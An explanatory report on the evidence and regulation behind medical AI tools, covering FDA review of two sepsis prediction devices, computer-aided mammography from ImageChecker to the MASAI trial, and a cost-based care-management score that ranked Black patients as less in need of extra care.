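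The FDA received Prenosis's De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore on 5 May 2023 and granted it on 2 April 2024, 333 days later. The statutory deadline for a decision is 120 days, but the 333 days include any time Prenosis spent answering the agency's questions. The ImmunoScore was the first AI tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised.

ImmunoScore is designed for a narrower question than Epic's model. A doctor who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can request a score, much as they would request a laboratory test. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of inflammation, and places the patient in one of four risk bands. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues from Prenosis and its partner hospitals explain that they left out anything that reflected clinicians' decisions or local habits.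 Antibiotic orders therefore can't raise the score. The doctor's suspicion determines who gets a score but doesn't affect how high it is.

For training, Prenosis used software that applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to medical records, but for the main test, doctors supplied the reference standard. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, three physicians read each patient's full record without knowing the ImmunoScore result. Each decided whether the patient had an infection, whether organs had begun to fail, and whether the infection was the cause. A physician who was unsure could answer "indeterminate" but then had to choose a definite answer, and the majority decided the case.

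This procedure can distinguish sepsis from organ failure with another cause more reliably than a billing code can. One weakness was that the physicians worked at the hospital that had treated the patient, although the FDA recommends using outsiders. Prenosis therefore had outside physicians judge 70 of the cases again from extracts of the records, and they agreed with the original verdict in 68.

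The test covered 698 patients from three hospitals, of whom 151 had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUC was 0.81, above the goal of 0.75 that Prenosis had set in advance.

| Risk band | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 13% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 37% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 70% |

Most of these results concern diagnosis more than prediction, because in 99 of the 151 septic patients, the sepsis had begun before the score was ready. Bhargava and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for those patients and 0.76 for the 52 who became septic later. They did not examine whether the score changes what doctors do or how patients fare.

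The FDA's review did change the evidence. Prenosis had planned a single test group that included patients from hospitals that had supplied training data. At the FDA's direction, the company separated out the patients from hospitals that had supplied none. Epic's first model had failed this kind of test at Michigan.

FDA (2024) also set special controls for every later device of this type. The most important one here requires the "ground truth", the agency's term for the reference standard, to be "clinically justified". The maker must describe how it decided which patients in the training and test data had sepsis. It must also justify its performance goals, test the software on representative patients who were not in the training data, and report results for different hospitals and demographic groups. Other controls cover missing or inaccurate inputs, whether staff interpret the output correctly,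 and what the label says. After the product goes on sale, the maker must monitor its performance and have a procedure for telling users how well it currently works. Such a notice could have helped the more than 100 organisations that had an outdated Epic model. None of the controls requires evidence that patients do better with the device.

### Bayesian Health: a continuous monitor

Bayesian Health's device is much closer to Epic's. It monitors all adults in acute care throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and displays a flag when the risk is high. The FDA received the submission on 6 March 2025 and cleared the device 420 days later, on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Bayesian Health (2026) says the device already had a Breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to promising devices to speed up their development and review.

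The company used the 510(k) route with ImmunoScore as its predicate, although the FDA's summary for ImmunoScore states that it is not a continuous monitoring or alert system. The new device uses 115 inputs instead of 22 and does not wait for a blood culture. The FDA's summary for the new device (FDA, 2026) nevertheless concludes that the intended use is the same and that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. This conclusion is generous, because a monitor can interrupt staff about any patient in the hospital, not just one whose doctor is already paying attention and has ordered a test.

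Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Software first ruled out the visits that showed no signs of infection and organ damage, using rules written by infectious disease specialists. Physicians then judged whether the remaining visits involved sepsis, and when it began, without seeing the software's output. They also reviewed a sample of the visits that the software had ruled out. They found sepsis in 233 visits, about 3%.

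The device flagged 185 of those 233 within 24 hours of onset, or 79.4%, and raised no flag in 89.5% of the visits without sepsis. Bayesian Health had required in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceed 80% for both figures. For septic patients the lower end was 74.2%, so the device failed. In its summary, the FDA acknowledges this and bases the clearance on the "totality" of performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct. Of the flagged patient visits, about 19% involved sepsis (185 of 969, calculated from the published numbers).

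Two features of this test recall Epic's first model. The inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations, so a doctor's response to a sick patient can raise the score. A flag also counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, even if treatment had already begun. The summary includes no separate results for flags raised before doctors acted, although Kamran and colleagues had shown two years earlier how much that could matter. The device may well pass a test limited to those earlier flags, as Epic's second version did, but the clearance doesn't establish that it would.

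The company has not validated the device in children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes, or trauma patients whose condition is not yet stable.

Some evidence on outcomes comes from an earlier form of the system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it, and five hospitals used it before Bayesian Health had any clearance. In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study by Adams, Henry and colleagues, mortality among septic patients was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

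All the patients in that comparison had received an alert, and the groups differed in how clinicians responded. A clinician might confirm an alert quickly because the case is clear-cut, or because the ward is quiet and well staffed, and in either case the patient might have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that the hospital recorded. Bhargava and colleagues, several of whom work for a competitor, also note that reviewers have raised concerns about the study's control group and about false positives. A trial that randomly assigned wards to have the alerts on or off would avoid the selection problem.

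### Better target, slower product?

Epic adopted much the same definition of sepsis as the reviewed companies without an order from the FDA, after doctors complained and outsiders published their tests. Prenosis began enrolling patients in 2017 and does not credit the FDA with its choice of Sepsis-3, which was already the international standard. So there is little sign that review forced either company to change its target. The FDA's rules did set a minimum standard. Epic's original label would have been very hard to defend as clinically justified, and a reviewer would have seen it before the first sale. The rules were less effective against the leakage problem, because they require the maker to justify who counts as septic but not to test predictions made before treatment.

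The comparison of speed depends on whether one measures the time to a check or the time to a sale.

| Product | Start | Outside check complete | Time | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version | Release in 2018 | Michigan test, 2021 | About 3 years | Hundreds of hospitals |
| Epic, second version | Release in August 2022 | Test at four health systems, February 2026 | 42 months | 731 hospitals by August 2025 |
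| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Submission in May 2023 | FDA decision, April 2024 | 333 days | Not yet on sale |
| Bayesian Health | Submission in March 2025 | FDA decision, April 2026 | 420 days | Earlier form (TREWS) already in hospitals |

FDA review delayed the two smaller products by roughly a year each, plus whatever time their makers spent preparing evidence to the agency's standard. Epic avoided that delay, but hospitals waited about three times as long for a thorough outside check of its models. They used the models on patients throughout that wait, including years of alerts from a first version that had the wrong target.

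The FDA's decision time explains only a small part of Epic's lead in adoption, because the hospitals already used Epic's software. Prenosis has to persuade hospitals to add a product and to run two blood tests that they don't routinely order for these patients. It also can't adjust its model to each hospital under the current authorisation, while Epic recommends doing so for its second version. This restriction may hold Prenosis back more than the 333 days the FDA took to decide. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, the score needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 to 37, even after each had tuned the model to its own patients.

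## Computer-aided mammography: approved on detection, judged on patient benefit

Neither Prenosis nor Bayesian Health had to show that patients do better with its sepsis software. Mammography software has a much longer record, so researchers could test whether accuracy was a good enough proxy for patient benefit. Screening programmes offer mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to women without symptoms so that doctors can find cancers early, when treatment is milder and more likely to work. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system in 1998 because it appeared to help radiologists find more cancers.

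### What the software marked

ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology, scanned X-ray films and searched the digital images for two kinds of feature. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes the process. One part of the program looked for microcalcifications, which appear as tiny bright specks, and placed a triangle wherever three or more lay within an area about 2.5 millimetres wide. The other part looked for masses, which appear as larger bright patches, and for the thin spokes that make a mass more likely to be cancerous. It marked these with an asterisk.

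A neural network had learned from hundreds of mammograms how such features corresponded to known cancers. The program gave each feature a weight and displayed a mark if the weight passed a threshold. Its objective was therefore to put marks where cancers were. The objective did not include how a radiologist would respond to the marks.

Under the software's instructions, radiologists were to read the films as usual, then switch on the marks and look again at the marked areas. Used this way, the software could add to a radiologist's findings but had no obvious way to remove any.

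### The evidence for approval

Radiologists were finding about 80 of every 100 cancers at screening and had overlooked the signs of about ten others. FDA (1998) reported that R2's ImageChecker raised the detection rate from about 80 to almost 88. The evidence came from R2's own clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms. An advisory panel unanimously endorsed the device. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the panel that the software could mark 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review.

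ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. According to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, the FDA received the application on 16 December 1997 and approved it 192 days later, on 26 June 1998.

The FDA was right to look at radiologists' detection rate as well as the software's, but the kind of study available was weak. Much of the early research used selected films, often from women already known to have cancer. According to Innolitics, a study for a rival system, MammoReader, started with 327 women with cancer and reviewed earlier mammograms that doctors had read as negative. This design can estimate how many missed cancers the software might have flagged, but it can't measure false alarms among healthy women, who make up more than 99% of those screened.

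### Payment and adoption

By 2001, radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress created a financial incentive through a law passed in 2000, which authorised an extra $15 per mammogram for technology that converts film to digital form, starting in April 2001, according to an industry summary, *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid $17.14 per use of the software in 2002 and $19.13 in 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

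The trade site AuntMinnie reported in 2002 that buyers had doubted the technology, partly because of its cost, but that the payments made it increasingly viable for centres performing at least 20 mammograms a day. At the 2002 rate, such a centre could bill about $340 a day for the software. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found from billing records that by 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, or 4.3 million a year.

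Payment may not explain all of this growth. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reports that some radiologists doubted money would much influence the decision to use the software. Clinics were also replacing film with digital machines, so they no longer had to scan films. But the software was little used in the three years after FDA approval, and the big increase came after Medicare began to pay. Congress decided that Medicare would pay years before anyone had published a large comparison of everyday screening with and without the software.

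### Two studies of everyday screening

That comparison came in 2007, almost nine years after approval. Researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammogram registries, examined 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. They matched the mammograms to cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven facilities had adopted ImageChecker, so the researchers could compare screening at those facilities before and after adoption.

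In 2015 the consortium published a second study, of digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. It covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists, who read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it.

| Measure | 2007 study, before software | 2007 study, after | 2015 study, without software | 2015 study, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
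| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalled for more tests, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

In the 2007 study, false alarms clearly rose and biopsies went up by 20%. The effect on sensitivity is much less certain, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 77% to 89%, which includes both no improvement and the 88% the FDA had expected.

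The software looked less harmful in larger samples, but still not beneficial. NEJM Clinician summarises a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, in which specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at facilities that adopted the software, while sensitivity did not change. The 2015 study found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. Among the 107 radiologists in that study who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This is a subgroup result, and radiologists may have used the software on harder cases, so it is weak evidence that the software caused missed cancers. Neither study found the benefit for which the FDA had approved the software, which was costing American health care more than $400 million a year.

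### How more marks can fail to help

Few women who are screened have cancer, and the software marked many harmless spots. According to the 2007 study, it put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and a radiologist would see nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that marked a cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of marks in a row has little reason to treat the next one differently.

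The computer's marks can also make radiologists more likely to recall women in general. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases. They identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases with the marks and 32% without, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy cases, up from 17%. This looks like a reasonable trade in the test, where about a quarter of the cases were cancers. In a real screening programme with about five cancers per 1,000 women, a seven-point rise in false alarms would mean recalling about 70 more healthy women for every 1,000 screened.

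The absence of a mark influences radiologists too. Patient Care reports a reading test in which the marks barely changed how often radiologists caught the cancers that the software had marked (83.1%, against 82.7% without the software). For visible cancers that it had left unmarked, their detection rate fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. If *m* is the share of cancers that the software marks, its net effect on sensitivity, in percentage points, is roughly:

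net effect = (0.4 × *m*) − (7.3 × (1 − *m*))

The result is positive only if *m* is above about 95%. The exact figure would differ in another test, but a small loss on unmarked cancers can cancel the gains elsewhere. That loss suggests that the radiologists were not using the software quite as instructed. Radiologists who complete a careful first reading and then only add findings shouldn't miss more cancers because a mark is absent, but those who expect help from the software may read less carefully the first time, or drop a suspicion about an area it didn't mark.

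The software also counted all cancers alike. It was especially likely to mark calcifications, often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that is much less dangerous than invasive cancer. At the facilities that adopted ImageChecker, these growths rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. In the 2015 study, radiologists found 1.2 of them per 1,000 mammograms with the software and 0.9 without it, but they did not find more invasive cancers with the software. Some of the early growths would have become invasive, so finding them may have helped some women. Others would never have caused harm, and detecting them correctly led to unnecessary treatment.

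The FDA has since moved this type of software from Class III to Class II. Its current rule, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, requires results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". Makers must test the device on enough cases from important groups of patients and report suitable accuracy measures, such as sensitivity and specificity. This should catch a product that only increases recalls. But the endpoint is still reader performance, so a maker does not have to show that the additional cancers detected are the dangerous ones.

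### A randomised trial of modern AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) came closer to measuring patient benefit. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software, Transpara, is a neural network that gives each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

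Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29%. Regulators who judged the software by detection could have approved it without further evidence.

MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, are more often fatal and need more invasive treatment than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. A programme can raise its detection rate by finding more harmless growths, but to reduce interval cancers it has to find tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed soon afterwards.

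*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse than ordinary screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

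Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity depends partly on the detection rate:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have risen to 78% if AI had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but prevented no interval cancers. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, whether or not they would have surfaced in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would not have, since AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only 0.2.

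Many of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them two years earlier may well help. Encouragingly, the sensitivity gain was in invasive cancer, not in the in-situ growths that the older software favoured. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Interval cancers are still a proxy for deaths, which would take longer to measure.

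The older software also had a favourable result in a large randomised trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) concluded that one radiologist using the software could be an alternative to two radiologists. Replacing a second reader is easier than improving on a first reader who already has time to look. MASAI also tested AI against two readers, whereas about half of the American facilities in the 2007 study never used a second reader. MASAI's results are therefore weak evidence of what Transpara adds for a radiologist who works alone.

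### What evidence newer devices have

ImageChecker had more evidence behind it than many AI devices the FDA has since cleared. Hayes (2025), in *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on a survey of 903 devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Of these, 505 (56%) had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them. That share overstates how much was known about benefit to patients, because a clinical performance study can consist entirely of accuracy results. ImageChecker's results on 40,000 mammograms would have been enough to place it among the 505.

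Makers can skip prospective testing because the 510(k) route, which nearly all of these devices use, doesn't require it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked whether this matters after sale by matching 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors, which clinical testing might catch, accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

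Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the clearance year and the medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test their products on patients may also be more careful in other ways. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall of those from other firms. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be because investors push for faster launches. It is also possibly because these companies' products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

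Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested retrospectively, on past records, and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. These figures are some evidence that testing is associated with fewer recalls, but not that prospective testing does better than retrospective testing. Recalls may be the wrong measure for comparing the two because, like adverse event reports, they depend on somebody noticing a defect.

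### Would outcome trials take too long?

Requiring an outcome trial for every device would delay useful ones, and MASAI indicates roughly how long the delay might be. Its final results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman joined. Enrolment took 20 months, the last women needed two years of follow-up, and analysis and publication took about 14 months more. The FDA had cleared Transpara by December 2019 (Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* lists the date), so a US rule requiring MASAI's final results before sale would have delayed its sale by at least six years.

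If the Swedish results carried over, screening would have found about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened during that wait, and radiologists would have spent far more time reading. A wait of that length would also hurt small, inexperienced firms most, the same firms that gained the most when the FDA relaxed its rules for older devices. The effect on what companies try to build is harder to measure, but Kunio Doi, who helped develop ImageChecker's algorithms, told Hardin in 1999 that proving the sensitivity of a system that could distinguish malignant growths from benign ones would be so expensive that it would probably deter companies from developing one. Software also changes during a long trial, and R2 had already updated ImageChecker by the time the 2007 study appeared.

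These are good reasons not to delay every device, but they don't justify leaving the question open for nine years. The consortium's researchers estimated that they would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the old software's effect on sensitivity reliably. Medicare alone covered 5.8 million screening mammograms in 2008, so two months of ordinary screening would have supplied enough. Clinics were adopting the software at different times anyway, and Medicare could have created the missing comparison group by paying the extra fee first to a randomly chosen half of those that wanted it.

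*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that MASAI's interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. This was enough to show that the AI was not obviously harming detection, but the interval cancers took longer to count.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. For software that will be used to screen millions of healthy women, five years would be about long enough for a trial like MASAI. For a device that only measures something doctors already know how to use, an accuracy study may be enough. Under a five-year limit, ImageChecker's approval would have expired in June 2003. By then Medicare had been paying the new fee for about two years, and even in 2004 radiologists used such software for only 39% of Medicare screening mammograms.

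## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of need

A score used to choose American patients for extra care had a more basic fault than ImageChecker, which was at least trained to find cancers. The score's developers trained it to predict medical spending, but the hospitals using it wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs.

Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so they rely on commercial risk scores to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, they apply such scores to roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers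 had the inputs, the scores, the training objective and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

The software predicted a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

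### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap came from using cost as the label. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and a model that predicts spending accurately learns this difference. Black patients also had less surgery and specialist care, and more of their spending went on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

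To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly, and didn't move up the sicker white patients who were also below the threshold.

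The retraining experiments are a more realistic guide. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
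| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are fairly good at finding expensive and sick patients, but the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first label to the third.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they appear to have corrected little of the score's racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients in each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

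The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In the maker's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study appeared in October 2019, about six years after its earliest patient data.

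### Why accuracy tests passed it

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill. Group A gets all the care it needs, but group B gets 40% as much, perhaps because the nearest clinic is far away.

| Health | People in each group | Yearly cost per person, group A | Yearly cost per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Moderately ill | 100 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
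| Well | 800 | $1,000 | $400 |

A programme has 200 places, and a model predicts every person's cost to the dollar. It ranks the 100 severely ill people in group A first and the 100 moderately ill people in group A second, which fills the programme. The 100 severely ill people in group B rank next and are left out, so half the places go to people who are less ill than they are.

This model scores perfectly on every test against cost. Its error is zero, its AUC for identifying the 200 most expensive people is 1, and it is perfectly calibrated in both groups, meaning that people with a given predicted cost do cost that much on average. A bigger data set or a more powerful method couldn't improve its predictions or change the ranking.

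The real score passed a similar test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs by race would have found almost nothing wrong. In 2016 an outside body, the Society of Actuaries, compared ten widely used tools, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

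Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a general argument for why such tests can't settle the choice of label. Let *o* stand for what the records contain, here a person's group and cost, and *z* for what they leave out, here how ill the person is. Any account of how the two are related has the form:

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* given *o*)

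The term p(*o*) is how often each kind of record occurs in the data. The term q is an assumption about how ill the people with each kind of record are. For any one record, the probabilities in q add up to 1, so summing over all levels of illness gives p(*o*) whichever q one chose. Every q therefore fits the records equally well. Statisticians call the true q non-identifiable from these data.

In the example, 100 people in group B cost $8,000 each. They might be severely ill and undertreated, or moderately ill and fully treated at clinics that charge a little less than group A's. Who should get a place depends on which explanation is true, but both would produce the same cost records, so a million more cost records wouldn't help to choose between them.

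Measures of illness that don't depend on cost can show whether a score tracks need. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which measure illness more directly than cost does. Mukundan and colleagues cite the detection of diabetic eye disease from photographs as a case with a well-grounded label, because ophthalmologists can see and grade the damage. The physicians who judged sepsis cases for Prenosis also provided a check of this kind. The count of chronic conditions is a weaker check, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. If that was true of Black patients here, the real gap in illness was larger than the measured one.

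Cost is a suitable label when an insurer only wants to forecast its spending, because the insurer can observe what it spends and ordinary accuracy testing suits the forecast well. The difficulty starts when somebody uses the forecast as a measure of need.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even a perfect measure of illness would not settle who should get a place in the programme, because it would not show whether the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, as the hospital assumed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an assumption can be wrong even when the predictions remain accurate.

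Their example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with a better predicted chance of surviving. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond to radiotherapy, while treating slow-growing ones achieves little.

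For a model that sorts patients into just two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors the model put in the group with the better outlook, and specificity is the share of non-survivors it put in the other group.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | (60/100 + 60/100) ÷ 2 = 0.60 |
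| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | (60/80 + 80/120) ÷ 2 = 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months. The model's AUC rises and its predictions look better, because the deaths occur in the group for which it had predicted early death.

A useful model can also look inaccurate once doctors act on it. Suppose that no one gets preventive treatment, and that 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.62. Doctors then treat the high-risk patients, heart attacks in that group fall to 20, and the AUC drops to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Withdrawing the model for poor accuracy would bring back the 20 heart attacks that treatment had prevented. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain low scores in studies such as the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's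 sepsis model, although Epic's different definition of sepsis seems a simpler explanation.

Calibration is a better warning sign. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but after the change only 20% of those patients survived. The heart attack model also became badly calibrated, but because it helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect. The direction of a calibration error can suggest harm or benefit, but a new drug or a sicker set of patients in the same months could also have caused the error.

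The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the work does not estimate how often the problem occurs, but it did appear in simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a rule denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Patients who have had stem-cell transplants then die more often because they never get the machine, and if the technology improves, nobody finds out that it could now save them.

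Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency plan to focus monitoring on predictive performance, which can miss this kind of harm. The researchers recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to a model and comparing outcomes for all the clinicians' patients. The Swedish mammography trial made a similar comparison but randomised women instead of clinicians.

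### Which rules apply to the score

Device law seems never to have applied to the care-management score. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for the administrative support of health care facilities from device law. The Act's examples include population health management and analysing past claims to predict future use of care, which comes close to describing this product. The hospital's data predate the Act, but even then a forecast of spending would have been hard to call a diagnosis or a treatment.

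American anti-discrimination law comes closer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, sex, age and other traits in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* says the definition covers anything that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart for triage. A score that prompts doctors to consider a patient for extra nursing probably qualifies. A hospital could still argue that the tool is administrative, and the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that many tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

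Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost score uses age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it. A version without those inputs might escape that duty and still rank Black patients too low, because spending itself reflects the bias. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, HHS declined to make developers share the liability. The hospital is therefore responsible for a label that the vendor chose and may not have disclosed. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava et al., 2025) uses a simulation to show how hard the rule is to interpret and comply with, and proposes a standard guide for hospitals.

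The rule survived a court challenge to other parts of the same regulation. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) lists the cancelled provisions, which concern gender identity, and confirms that the rest remain in force. Enforcement is less certain, because in July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintentional discriminatory effects under its regulations for Title VI, the older civil rights law on race and national origin. It will now consider statistical disparities only as evidence of intent. Nobody appears to have intended the gap in the cost score, and the software didn't use race.

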